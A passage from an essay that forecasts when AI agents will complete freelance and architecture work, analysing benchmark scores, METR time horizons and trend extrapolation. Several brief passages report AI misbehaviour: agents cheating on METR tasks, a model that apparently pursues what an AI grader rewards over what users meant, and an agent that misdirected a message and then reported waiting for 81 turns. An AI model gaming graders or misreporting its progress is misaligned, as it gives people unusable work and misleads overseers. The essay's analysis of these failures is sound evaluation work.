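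Results from the audit project suggest that such updates get lost when agents have to carry them beyond their direct response to the reviewer. All seven agents met the criteria for dealing with the reviewer's comments directly, but four carried the changes through to the related documents, and only one made the changes traceable across the files.

Multiplying step scores leaves out these faults and makes the forecast too optimistic. The gap in DeliverBench also reflects additional criteria that the final package has to meet, so it doesn't measure these faults alone. Agents scored higher on consistency between files than on the quality of individual final files, so the joins are only part of the problem. However, files can also be consistent because they repeat the same mistake.

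Carrying work forward can also help. In a forensic accounting project, Opus 5 scored zero on the second subtask because it had not handed in a required workbook. During the third subtask, it noticed that the file was missing and rebuilt it, with 3,327 rows of transactions. Its final package scored 84, the best of the seven, whereas multiplying the subtask scores would have given zero.

### Steps that nobody listed

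A list of steps describes how a job should go, so it tends to leave out what the agent must do when something unexpected happens. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, then download it and start a server. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Few people listing the steps for this task would have included noticing that the message had gone to the wrong person.

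Rubrics can also be incomplete. Artificial Analysis later changed its legal test so that a document that meets every criterion but contains a serious invented fact receives no credit. The original criteria evidently missed some flaws that make a document unusable. An omitted step can only lower the true success rate, so an incomplete list makes the forecast too optimistic.

### Why a score near the floor can jump

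The product rule was part of an earlier dispute about sudden progress in AI. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues reported that language models seemed to gain some abilities abruptly as they grew larger. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring had produced many of these jumps. In one example, GPT-3 models adding four-digit numbers received credit only if every digit of the answer was right. When the researchers gave partial credit for close answers, the scores rose smoothly with model size.

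Wei answered that people who ask for a sum want the correct sum, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that performance on some tasks was no better than guessing until the model became good enough at predicting text, even on a smooth measure. All-or-nothing scoring therefore explains some of the jumps, but probably not all.

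The arithmetic in that dispute still applies, though the models are long out of date. If the RLI's projects had 20 equally hard, independent steps, raising the success rate per step from 70% to 80% would add about three completed projects out of 240, which could be mistaken for noise. Raising it from 95% to 99% would add about 110. A flat score near zero is therefore weak evidence that agents have stopped improving. Wei's point also holds for clients, who would see almost no usable work for a long time and then a lot of it within a few model generations.

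A score near zero is not always about to jump. One way to measure the underlying progress is to count near misses. For its legal test, Artificial Analysis now reports how often a model misses no criteria, at most one, or at most two. It is a good sign if more tasks fail by a single criterion and that criterion varies from run to run. If the model always misses the same one, as may be the case for the habit-tracking app, the full-pass rate can stay at zero while the average share of criteria met approaches 100%.

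### Estimating the floor plan step by step

An architect who wants to apply this to the floor-plan commission should begin by listing every reason clients sent back work on past jobs. This is more likely to reveal forgotten steps than describing the ideal workflow. The list of steps should include only those whose results someone can judge separately.

The next task is to score each step, giving the agent correct input every time. When it models the bathroom, for instance, it should work from a correct floor plan. The score measures how often the step succeeds when all earlier steps have gone right, which is the rate to multiply across steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) estimates a single success rate from a random sample of steps. That works for its puzzle, where every step is a similar move of one disk, but drawing and rendering are too different to share one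 rate.

With invented numbers, the scores might be:

| Step | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Read the scanned plan and measurements | 90% |
| Draw the floor plan with dimensions | 90% |
| Propose furniture layouts | 95% |
| Build the 3D model of the bathroom | 70% |
| Render it | 85% |
| Export and check the files | 95% |

The product of the rates is 43%. Small errors in the scores compound, so if every rate were five points lower, the product would be 30%.

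To test the connections between steps, the architect lets the agent continue from its own files, then changes one wall measurement and checks whether the plan, the 3D model and the renders all update to match. If the parts agree in 60% of the packages in which each part is correct by itself, the estimate falls from 43% to 26%.

Finally, the agent does 40 whole commissions without help, and the architect accepts ten of them, a full-pass rate of 25%. With so few commissions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 40%. That range includes 26% but not 43%, so the joins were worth testing. If the architect had accepted only two, the list would probably be missing a step. If the architect had accepted 25, the agent would probably be repairing its own errors or failing mainly on a few difficult commissions, though the architect might also have been too lenient.

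The breakdown also shows which improvements should change the forecast most. Raising the 3D modelling step from 70% to 95% would increase the estimate from 26% to 35%, while raising agreement between the files from 60% to 95% would increase it to 41%. With these numbers, evidence that a new model keeps its files consistent should raise the forecast more than evidence that it builds better 3D models.

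## Using task length to predict success

The architect had to score six steps and grade 40 complete attempts to make a step-by-step estimate for one kind of commission. Another method takes less work and starts from the number of hours a professional would need for a task. If an agent's success rate falls steadily as tasks get longer, a forecaster can test the agent on some tasks, draw the curve, and read off the chance of success at another length. METR's time horizons are based on this idea. It works fairly well for software, but agents do about as well on long RLI projects as on short ones.

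### How METR measures a horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. For most tasks, it pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to finish as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

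The agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the agent's successes and failures against the logarithm of human time. On a logarithmic scale, going from one hour to two is as large a step as going from eight to sixteen. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

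The curve has a simple formula in terms of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For an agent with a 50% horizon of h and a task of length t:

odds of success = e^(β × log₂(h/t))

When t equals h, the odds of success are one, a 50% chance. The slope β measures how strongly success depends on length. It averages roughly 0.6 on METR's own tasks, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), so each doubling of length divides the odds by about 1.8. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 214 minutes. With the average slope, it would complete 65% of tasks half that long, 35% of tasks twice that long, and 80% of tasks about 43 minutes long.

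An agent's time horizon is measured by how long tasks take a person. An agent with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would. The task also has to be a single piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one.

A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks whose length is near its 50% horizon. When METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded at about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long and always failed at another third. A couple of trial runs on the task itself may therefore be more informative than its length.

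### The latest values

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the horizons:

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

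Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about four hours.

The warning reflects a shortage of hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had human times for five of those. If a model completes nearly all the tasks, the position of its curve depends on a few whose lengths are mostly estimates, so small choices in the analysis matter more. In March, METR (2026) described a fix to a modelling mistake that had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. The treatment of cheating made a far larger difference to GPT-5.6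 Sol's horizon.

Adding longer tasks takes a lot of work. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* notes that even the current, incomplete set of human times took several researcher-years to collect, and expects longer tasks to be harder to build and less valid.

The measured speed of growth also depends on the task suite. The 50% horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019. For models since 2023, the doubling time is 131 days on the new suite and 165 on the old one; for models since 2024, it is 89 and 109. Changing the tasks alone shortened these recent doubling times by about a fifth. It also raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%.

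On 20 November 2026, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### A half-life for agents

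A 50% horizon would be more useful if it also revealed an agent's success rate at other lengths. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a rule for this. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, measured in human time. Its success rate then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon, T50, is its half-life. The chance of completing a task of length t is:

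success rate = 2^(−t/T50)

This is the product rule applied to minutes instead of steps, so doubling a task's length squares the success rate. An agent with an eight-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task but only a 25% chance of completing two in a row, so it doesn't have a 16-hour horizon.

Under the formula, every other horizon is a fixed fraction of T50. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 of T50, the 90% horizon is about a seventh, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came reasonably close to the predicted 0.32, with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25.

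On its original task suite, METR measured a 50% horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. If the chance of failure per minute of task length were constant, the 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes. Opus 4.5 was therefore much better at long tasks than its results on short ones would predict under that assumption.

One explanation is that failures come early. An agent may misread a task at the start, and if it gets past that point it is more likely to finish. Ord had already noticed this pattern in people, who completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 6% of the 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%.

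Ord also acknowledged that tasks of mixed difficulty would produce the same pattern. If an agent always fails some short tasks and always completes some long ones, its average success rate falls slowly with task length even if its chance of failure is constant throughout each task. GPT-5's results between 90 minutes and three hours show that METR's tasks are mixed in this way.

In February 2026 Ord withdrew his claim that the failure rate is constant. He explained in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that a new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has one more parameter, called the shape. A shape of 1 means a constant failure rate, and a shape below 1 means that failure becomes less likely as the task goes on. Every AI model's shape was significantly below 1, with most near 0.6, while the shape for people was about 0.37. The shape hardly changed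 as models improved, so newer models fail less often at every stage, but their failure rate falls over the task in much the same way as before.

With a shape of 0.6, the predicted 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon, which is closer to Opus 4.5's ratio of 0.09 but still too high. Matching that ratio would require a shape of about 0.48, between the typical model's shape and people's. Ord expected the analysis to find a shape like this for Opus 4.5 and was puzzled that the estimate was about the same as for other models.

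Part of the answer may be that the 27-minute figure is unreliable. METR's curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit short and long tasks separately. If a model improves on the longest tasks, the whole curve flattens and may cross 80% success at a shorter task length, even though the model is no worse at short tasks. METR (2026) acknowledges this weakness in a note on the method's limitations.

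Fithian's (2026) later reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives another reason for doubt. It used a more flexible curve on 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Outside that range, difficulty rises roughly with the logarithm of human time. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A small change in the success rate could also move an 80% horizon a long way if the horizon falls between two and 30 minutes, as Opus 4.5's did.

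The three curves agree near the 50% horizon and diverge away from it. With a Weibull shape of 0.6 and a logistic slope of 0.6, they give:

| Task length | Constant failure rate | Weibull | METR's logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of T50 | 93% | 84% | 88% |
| One quarter of T50 | 84% | 74% | 77% |
| Equal to T50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times T50 | 6% | 20% | 23% |
| Ten times T50 | 0.1% | 6% | 12% |

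The constant rate overestimates success on short tasks and underestimates it on long ones. The other two curves fit the data almost equally well, but Ord notes that the Weibull curve can put the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what the logistic curve predicts. Measuring the 99% horizon directly is also difficult. METR's note suggests that it would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, nearly all of them free of faults. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed on only 98%.

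*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that even the 80% values are too high by a factor of about ten, because they describe a task of typical difficulty for its length. Difficulty varies among tasks of the same length, and hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it, since a rate of 80% can rise by only 20 points but fall by 80. If that is right, Mythos Preview's 80% horizon falls from four hours to about 24 minutes for a task picked at random. A forecaster who needs high reliability should therefore test the agent on tasks of the required length instead of extrapolating from a 50% horizon.

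### Long projects on the RLI are no harder

All of these curves assume that longer tasks are harder. The RLI can be used to test that assumption on freelance work because it records how many hours each project took a person. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by those hours in July 2026, success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. The Center concluded that a time horizon would fit the data poorly and decided to keep reporting the automation rate.

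The difference from METR's results is large. With METR's average slope, an agent that completed 30% of two-hour projects would complete only about 2% of 64-hour projects. Even Fable 5 completed only 38 of the 240 projects, so the slight rise in success on longer projects could easily be chance. But a drop that steep should still have been visible.

The Center argues that the kind of work matters more than the time it takes a person. A skilled professional can transcribe a piece of music or playtest a real-time game quickly, but agents still can't do either. Current models take minutes to do other jobs that would take a person hours, including some digital art and coding.

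Inaccurate hours may also be part of the explanation. METR times several people on a task where it can, and tells them to work quickly. Mazeika and colleagues relied on each professional's own report of how long a finished job had taken. A slow worker or a bad memory could put a project in the wrong length group, and enough of these errors would hide some of the effect of length. The errors would have to be very large to hide all of it, because some projects took more than 100 hours.

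Mixing trades could also hide an effect of length. Suppose agents do well on long coding projects and badly on short music transcriptions. The combined success rate would rise with length, even if long coding projects were harder than short ones. The flat line therefore rules out a single horizon for the whole RLI, but a horizon might still predict success within architecture alone. Testing that would take many more architecture projects than the RLI is likely to have.

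Task length can also fail to predict success within a single field. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI's o1 did about equally well on cheap and expensive jobs. This surprised METR, because the jobs seem to require skills similar to those in its own tasks, where length does predict success. Price is only a rough proxy for hours, but expensive jobs should still be harder on average.

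Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give a time horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which would be misleading because the test included no videos nearly that long. METR suspects that the number of steps needed to answer a question barely grows with the length of the video. Someone asked about an hour-long film may need to check only a few moments in it. Length should matter most when longer tasks have more steps that must all succeed, as in debugging a program where each fix reveals another fault.

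### Horizons in other kinds of work

METR compared nine benchmarks in 2025 to find out whether its software results applied elsewhere. Software, mathematics and science questions had similar horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes or more, which doubled every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use, where the agent looks at a screen and clicks, were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. That gap equals five to seven doublings, or about two years if horizons double every four months. Tesla's self-driving system improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months.

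The computer-use result is the most relevant to design work, because an agent modelling a bathroom has to operate a graphical program, but it is also among the least certain. METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, its main test of visual computer use, so it couldn't measure how success changed with task length and assumed the same slope as for software. If task length affects success less on OSWorld than in software, the estimated gap and growth rate could both be wrong.

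The gap may also have changed since. OSWorld traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, which looks like a perception problem. Models have since become much better at locating items on a screen, so this cause is probably much less common. A forecaster who divided a current software horizon by 100 to get one for floor plans would be using a 2025 ratio for a weakness that has since shrunk, and drawing architecture is also a different task from clicking through menus.

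### Messier work

Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Ord notes that a script can score all of them, the agent doesn't have to deal with other agents, and resource limits are loose. METR calls tasks without these conveniences messier, and the original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that agents did worse on them. In later work, METR found that performance dropped substantially when it judged the result as a whole instead of running automatic tests. For example, maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes that passed the tests.

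METR's human times also come from professionals who are new to the task, as the agent is. An employee who knows the project would often finish a task that METR counts as two hours in far less time, so the agent's horizon may look longer than it would be in that employee's job.

Data from inside AI companies suggest that the combined effect is large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, uses OpenAI and Google data on how often their models complete the companies' own work. It puts the 80% horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Extrapolating METR's benchmark to current models gives horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

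The essay treats this as evidence that the benchmark charts are badly misleading about real work, but some of the gap comes from how people count the hours. According to the essay, an expert in the field can be up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed. Dividing the gap by ten leaves a factor of three or four, which messier tasks and stricter judgement could plausibly explain. The benchmark figure is also an extrapolation, because METR can't measure the newest models reliably. The essay's warning is still right for anyone applying a horizon of several hours to an ordinary working day.

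The models did poorly on the tasks in METR's November update that depend on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America attributes part of the contrast to the difficulty of training models on work that a computer can't check. Design work is probably closer to the judgement tasks than to METR's original suite, because a computer can't check it either.

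### When to use a horizon in a forecast

A time horizon belongs in a forecast if it was measured on the same kind of work, if measurements show that success falls as tasks of that kind get longer, and if the grading was about as strict as the forecast's standard for success. The human completion times also need to come from the same sort of worker the forecast assumes.

For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, the curve gives a success rate of about 54% on a ten-hour task. That is not a usable estimate for a ten-hour floor-plan commission, because the horizon was measured on software tasks. Nobody has shown that long architecture commissions are harder for agents than short ones, and a client would judge the drawings, whereas a script graded the software tasks.

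The architect could measure a horizon instead. Suppose an agent attempts 40 old commissions that took about four hours each and 40 that took about 16, and the architect would accept 60% of the short ones and 30% of the long ones. The odds of success fall from 1.5 to 0.43 over two doublings of length, so the slope is 0.63 in log-odds per doubling and the 50% horizon is about six hours. The curve predicts about 45% success on an eight-hour commission, which is a reasonable starting point because eight hours lies between the lengths tested. With only 80 commissions, though, the slope could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.1.

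METR doesn't calculate a horizon for a benchmark if the slope is below 0.25 for more than half of the models. At 0.25, doubling the length divides the odds of success by only 1.28. A limit like this is useful because a small slope can produce a horizon far longer than any task in the data. If the architect accepted 55% of the long commissions instead of 30%, the slope would be 0.1 and the formula would give a horizon of 62 hours, although no commission took more than about 16. At 58%, the horizon would be about 3,600 hours. When length makes so little difference, the architect should use the plain success rate, which is a little under 60%, for commissions of either size.

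## Extrapolating from a low score

A success rate describes only the agents tested. Forecasting how later agents will do requires scores from several dates and an assumption about how the trend will continue. In July 2026, projections based on three common assumptions had agents completing half of the RLI's projects in December 2026, January 2027 and March 2028. Scores published since then have ruled out the slowest projection.

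### The record so far

Mazeika and colleagues published the first results on 30 October 2025. The main scores since then are:

| Date | Model | Automation rate | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
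| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The September date is Astra's release date. The last column assumes 240 projects because the published scores all correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240. Scale Labs writes that its leaderboard uses only the 230 private projects, but 2.5% of 230 would be 5.75 projects.

Some reports give Fable 5 a score of 16.1%, including *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the evaluators had results for only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. Fable 5 had completed 35 of those 218. If it had failed all 22 missing projects, its score would have been 14.6%. Its final score of 15.8% implies that it completed three of them.

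### Three curves through two points

The simplest way to forecast is to draw a curve through the first score and the best score of July 2026, about eight months later, and extend it until it reaches 50%.

A linear forecast assumes that the score rises by the same number of percentage points every month. The score rose by 13.3 points in eight months, or 1.66 a month. At that rate, it would take another 20.6 months to gain the 34.2 points needed to reach 50%, which would happen in March 2028.

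An exponential forecast assumes that the score keeps doubling at a fixed interval. Going from 2.5% to 15.8% takes log₂(15.8/2.5) = 2.66 doublings, or one every three months. At that rate, the score would reach 50% after another 1.66 doublings, or five months, in December 2026.

A logistic forecast assumes that the odds of success, rather than the success rate, grow by a constant factor each month. The odds rose from 0.026 (2.5/97.5) to 0.188 (15.8/84.2) in eight months, a factor of 7.3, or 1.28 per month. At that pace, they would reach 1, which is a 50% success rate, in ln(5.3)/ln(1.28), or about 6.7 months, in January 2027.

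The exponential cannot hold near 100%, because it would put the score at 100% in March 2027 and 200% three months later. Doubling the 99 completed projects requires 99 more, and the next doubling requires another 198 when only 42 would remain. The logistic curve avoids this problem. It looks like an exponential while the score is low, rises fastest around 50%, and then flattens as it approaches 100%.

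### What the later scores did to the forecasts

Two later results can test these curves, since none of the three used them:

| Curve fitted in July | Forecast for early September | Forecast for 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 19% | 23% |
| Logistic | 24% | 35% |
| Exponential | 26% | 43% |
| Actual best score | 20.8% | 41.3% |

In September, the linear forecast was the closest, and a forecaster might have concluded that progress was slowing. Ten weeks later, the linear forecast was off by 18 points and the exponential forecast was almost exactly right.

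The November result favours the exponential over the logistic curve less clearly than the table suggests. The 95% interval for 99 successes out of 240 runs from about 35% to 48%, which just includes the logistic forecast. That forecast is itself uncertain because it depends on the few successes at launch.

An earlier forecast would have been less accurate. Someone who fitted curves in February 2026 to the first two record scores would have predicted about 6% (linear) or 8% (exponential or logistic) for July. Those predictions are close to the scores of GPT-5.5 (6.3%) and Opus 4.8 (8.3%), but Fable 5's score made them too low by a factor of about two.

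Refitting the curves to the first score and the November one gives new dates:

| Curve | Reaches 50% | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | February 2027 | February 2028 |
| Logistic | December 2026 | August 2027 |
| Exponential | December 2026 | February 2027 |

The curves now give nearly the same date for 50%, mostly because 50% is so close, but their dates for 90% are still a year apart. The dates are also too precise, because the record rises only when someone tests a new model. It stayed at 4.17% for months and then almost quadrupled in one announcement.

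### How much six successes can show

Scale Labs gives no confidence interval for the automation rate, but a forecaster can calculate one. The 95% interval is about 1.2% to 5.3% for Manus, which had six successes out of 240, and 12% to 21% for Fable 5, which had 38. Manus's interval is narrower in percentage points but much wider relative to its rate, and the uncertainty in an exponential fit depends on this relative width. When both errors are combined, the doubling time between October and July could have been from about two to five and a half months. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from Manus having only six successes at launch.

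These intervals treat the 240 projects as a random sample of similar work, which is right for estimating how agents do on freelance projects in general. A forecast of only the RLI's next score involves a fixed set of projects, so random variation comes from differences between runs and between graders. That interval should be narrower, because an agent will fail some projects every time and complete others almost every time.

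Choosing the best score at each date adds an upward bias. If five agents each had a true success rate of 2% and their results were independent, the best of the five would score about 3% on average by luck. The bias is probably smaller in practice, because every agent attempts the same projects and their results are therefore not fully independent. It matters most when scores are near zero, where one lucky project adds 0.4 percentage points to a score of 2% or 3%. On the leaderboard, GPT-5.2 scored 2.5% at one reasoning setting and 2.08% at another, a difference of one project.

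### The choice of model and the setup

Fable 5's result had a large effect on the July forecasts. If Anthropic had not released it, Opus 4.8 would have held the record with 8.3%, and the same calculations would have given these dates for 50%:

| Curve | With Fable 5 | Without Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | March 2028 | April 2031 |
| Logistic | January 2027 | October 2027 |
| Exponential | December 2026 | July 2027 |

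A single model therefore moved the linear forecast by three years. The record score is the right series for estimating what the best available agent can do, but it is a poor guide to a typical new model. The Decoder notes that Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.25%, below several older systems. An architect whose office can use only one company's models should fit the trend to that company's scores instead.

The better setup in July 2026 also makes the curve steeper, by an unknown amount. If that setup would have doubled Manus's score to 5%, better models would account only for the rise from 5% to 15.8%. The doubling time would then be 4.8 months instead of three, and the exponential would reach 50% in March 2027. A forecaster who expects setups to keep improving can leave this gain in the trend. But the increase in running time from one hour to 24 hours is hard to repeat, because another 24-fold increase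 would bring it to 24 days, too long for clients who need a floor plan within a week.

With so few dates, no statistical test can distinguish between these explanations. The three July scores came out together, and the difference between GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 equals about four months of the trend.

### Seeing progress before anything succeeds

When almost every project fails, the RLI's Elo scores can still show progress because they come from direct comparisons between agents' deliverables. The comparisons draw on all 240 projects, while the automation rate near the floor depends on a handful. Manus completed six projects and Opus 4.6 completed ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Suppose reviewers preferred the newer agent's work on 144 of the 240 projects, or 60%. The 95% interval would run from 54% to 66%, which is good evidence that the newer agent is better. A 60% win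 rate corresponds to an Elo lead of about 70 points.

A forecaster in October 2025 could have used these ratings to judge whether an automation rate of 2.5% meant that progress had stalled. Newer models were already beating older ones, so agents were improving even though the automation rate was flat. But the ratings could not have shown when clients would start to accept the work. An agent that models a recognisable ring will beat one that models a shapeless lump, even though a jeweller's client would reject both.

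### What happened to other tests that began near zero

Another way to forecast is to look at how scores have changed on similar tests, and four are natural candidates. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. In ARC-AGI-2, a system must work out the rule behind a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one. ARC-AGI-3 consists of the puzzle games described earlier. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of expert-written academic questions from the two organisations that built the RLI.

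| Test | Best score at launch | Latest high score | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 98% (September 2026) | 14 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | single digits (March 2025) | 95% (September 2026) | 18 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 79% (November 2026) | 8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | under 10% (January 2025) | 65% (September 2026) | 20 |
| RLI | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) | 12 |

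The first FrontierMath score comes from *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026), and OpenAI reported the latest, for GPT-6 Astra. The two scores are for different sets of problems, because Epoch AI replaced the tier's original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 in June 2026. The correction may explain part of the rise from 5% to 98%, but it can't explain a large part.

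The latest scores for ARC-AGI-2 and Humanity's Last Exam come from Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Fable 5.1 scored 65% on the exam using tools such as web search, while the launch scores were for models without tools.

Both ARC-AGI-3 scores were measured in a neutral scaffold. The launch score is Opus 4.6's, from ARC Prize's paper on the test, and Fable 5.2's 79% is from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Fable 5.2 also scored 97.7% in the scaffold that preserves a model's reasoning, but that isn't comparable with the launch score.

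OSWorld 2.0, the test of computer use, fits this class less well because its scores are too high to show how scores rise from near zero. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and Fable 5.1 scored 72.9%. The test has also changed since then. On version 2.1, Mowshowitz lists Fable 5.2 at 89% with partial credit and 55% under strict grading. Compared with the earlier 72.9%, the 89% would make computer use seem to have improved quickly, while the 55% would make it seem to have got much worse.

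Judging roughly by growth in the odds of success, progress on the RLI has so far been at an ordinary pace for a test of this kind. The odds rose by a factor of about 1.3 a month on the RLI, compared with about 1.6 on FrontierMath Tier 4 and about 1.2 on Humanity's Last Exam.

But people tend to remember the tests that models went on to beat, and forecasts from a reference class chosen that way will always predict fast progress. Mowshowitz reports that on the Legal Agent Benchmark, Fable 5.2 raised the best Claude score only from 6.4% to 7.2%, and Astra scored 8.6%. This example of slow progress may not last, because a week after Fable 5.2's release, IBTimes UK reported OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra passes more than twice as many tasks as Fable 5.2 on Artificial Analysis' version of the test.

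A fairer reference class selects tests by their starting score, before anyone knows the outcome. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a benchmark by the research firm SemiAnalysis, is one current candidate. It covers eleven fields, including chip design, finance and law, and the best model scored 12% in early November. Someone assembling the class today should include GDPx and keep it even if the best score is still 12% in a year.

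### Does the comparison fit design work?

Computers can grade most of the answers in these tests. A FrontierMath problem has a checkable solution, an ARC grid is right or wrong, and the questions in Humanity's Last Exam have fixed answers. This makes the tests cheap to run and the skills easier to train. A company can have its model attempt thousands of similar problems, use a program to grade the attempts, and reward the model for correct answers.

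Nobody can yet grade client acceptance this way. Three RLI graders spend 11.4 minutes each on a deliverable, so grading 100,000 practice attempts would take 57,000 hours, or roughly 30 years of full-time work. The Center for AI Safety's AI judge would be much faster, but about two-thirds of the work it accepted from GPT-5.5 was bad. If a company trained a model with such a judge, it would mostly reward work that no client wanted, and the model would learn to produce more of it.

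This may already be happening elsewhere. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will value, even where that differs from what the user meant. He is reporting his own and other users' impressions, which are weak evidence about how OpenAI trained the model, but they match the failure one would expect from training against a lenient judge.

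The difference in grading gives good reason to expect design work to improve more slowly than mathematics. But the RLI score rose to 41.3% with human graders throughout, which limits how much slower we should expect that improvement to be. The score may have risen because scripts can check parts of a design job, and training on those parts helps with the whole. Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5.2 scored 75% without tools on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, compared with 49% for the best earlier Claude model. With tools, the score rose from 65% to 83%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also reports better vision.

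The jump on the RLI, from Fable 5.1's 17.9% to 41.3% in about ten weeks, may therefore come partly from the 3D and technical drawing projects. Scores by category would show whether it did. An architect should raise the forecast for floor plans by more than the total score alone would justify if most of the new successes are in those categories, and by less if they are mostly in web development and data analysis.

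### Reasons to expect slower progress

One reason is cost. The spending limit for agents rose from $30 a project to as much as $150 for Fable 5, while clients paid professionals a median of $200. Another fivefold increase would allow $750, more than most clients paid. If the score rose largely because agents spent more, there is little room left to improve it that way on ordinary commissions. However, the agent figures are limits, not actual spending, and the Center for AI Safety says it still plans to study how results change with cost.

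The remaining projects are probably also harder than the completed ones. Agents first complete the projects that suit them, and those left include some that require skills they lack, such as transcribing music. Such a limit can go unnoticed in the score for a long time. Suppose agents will never complete 30% of the projects without some new ability. A logistic curve that levels off at 70% fits the first score and the November score as well as one that levels off at 100%. The 70% curve reaches 50% in January 2027, only a few weeks later than the 100% curve, but it never reaches 90%.

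Fable 5.2's results on other tests were also uneven. According to Mowshowitz, it improved only minimally over Opus 5.5 on some benchmarks and did worse than Opus 5.5 on two tests of office work in which a judge compares the deliverables. Hong found that neither Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. If the RLI's jump reflected a general improvement in professional work, these results would probably show it more clearly.

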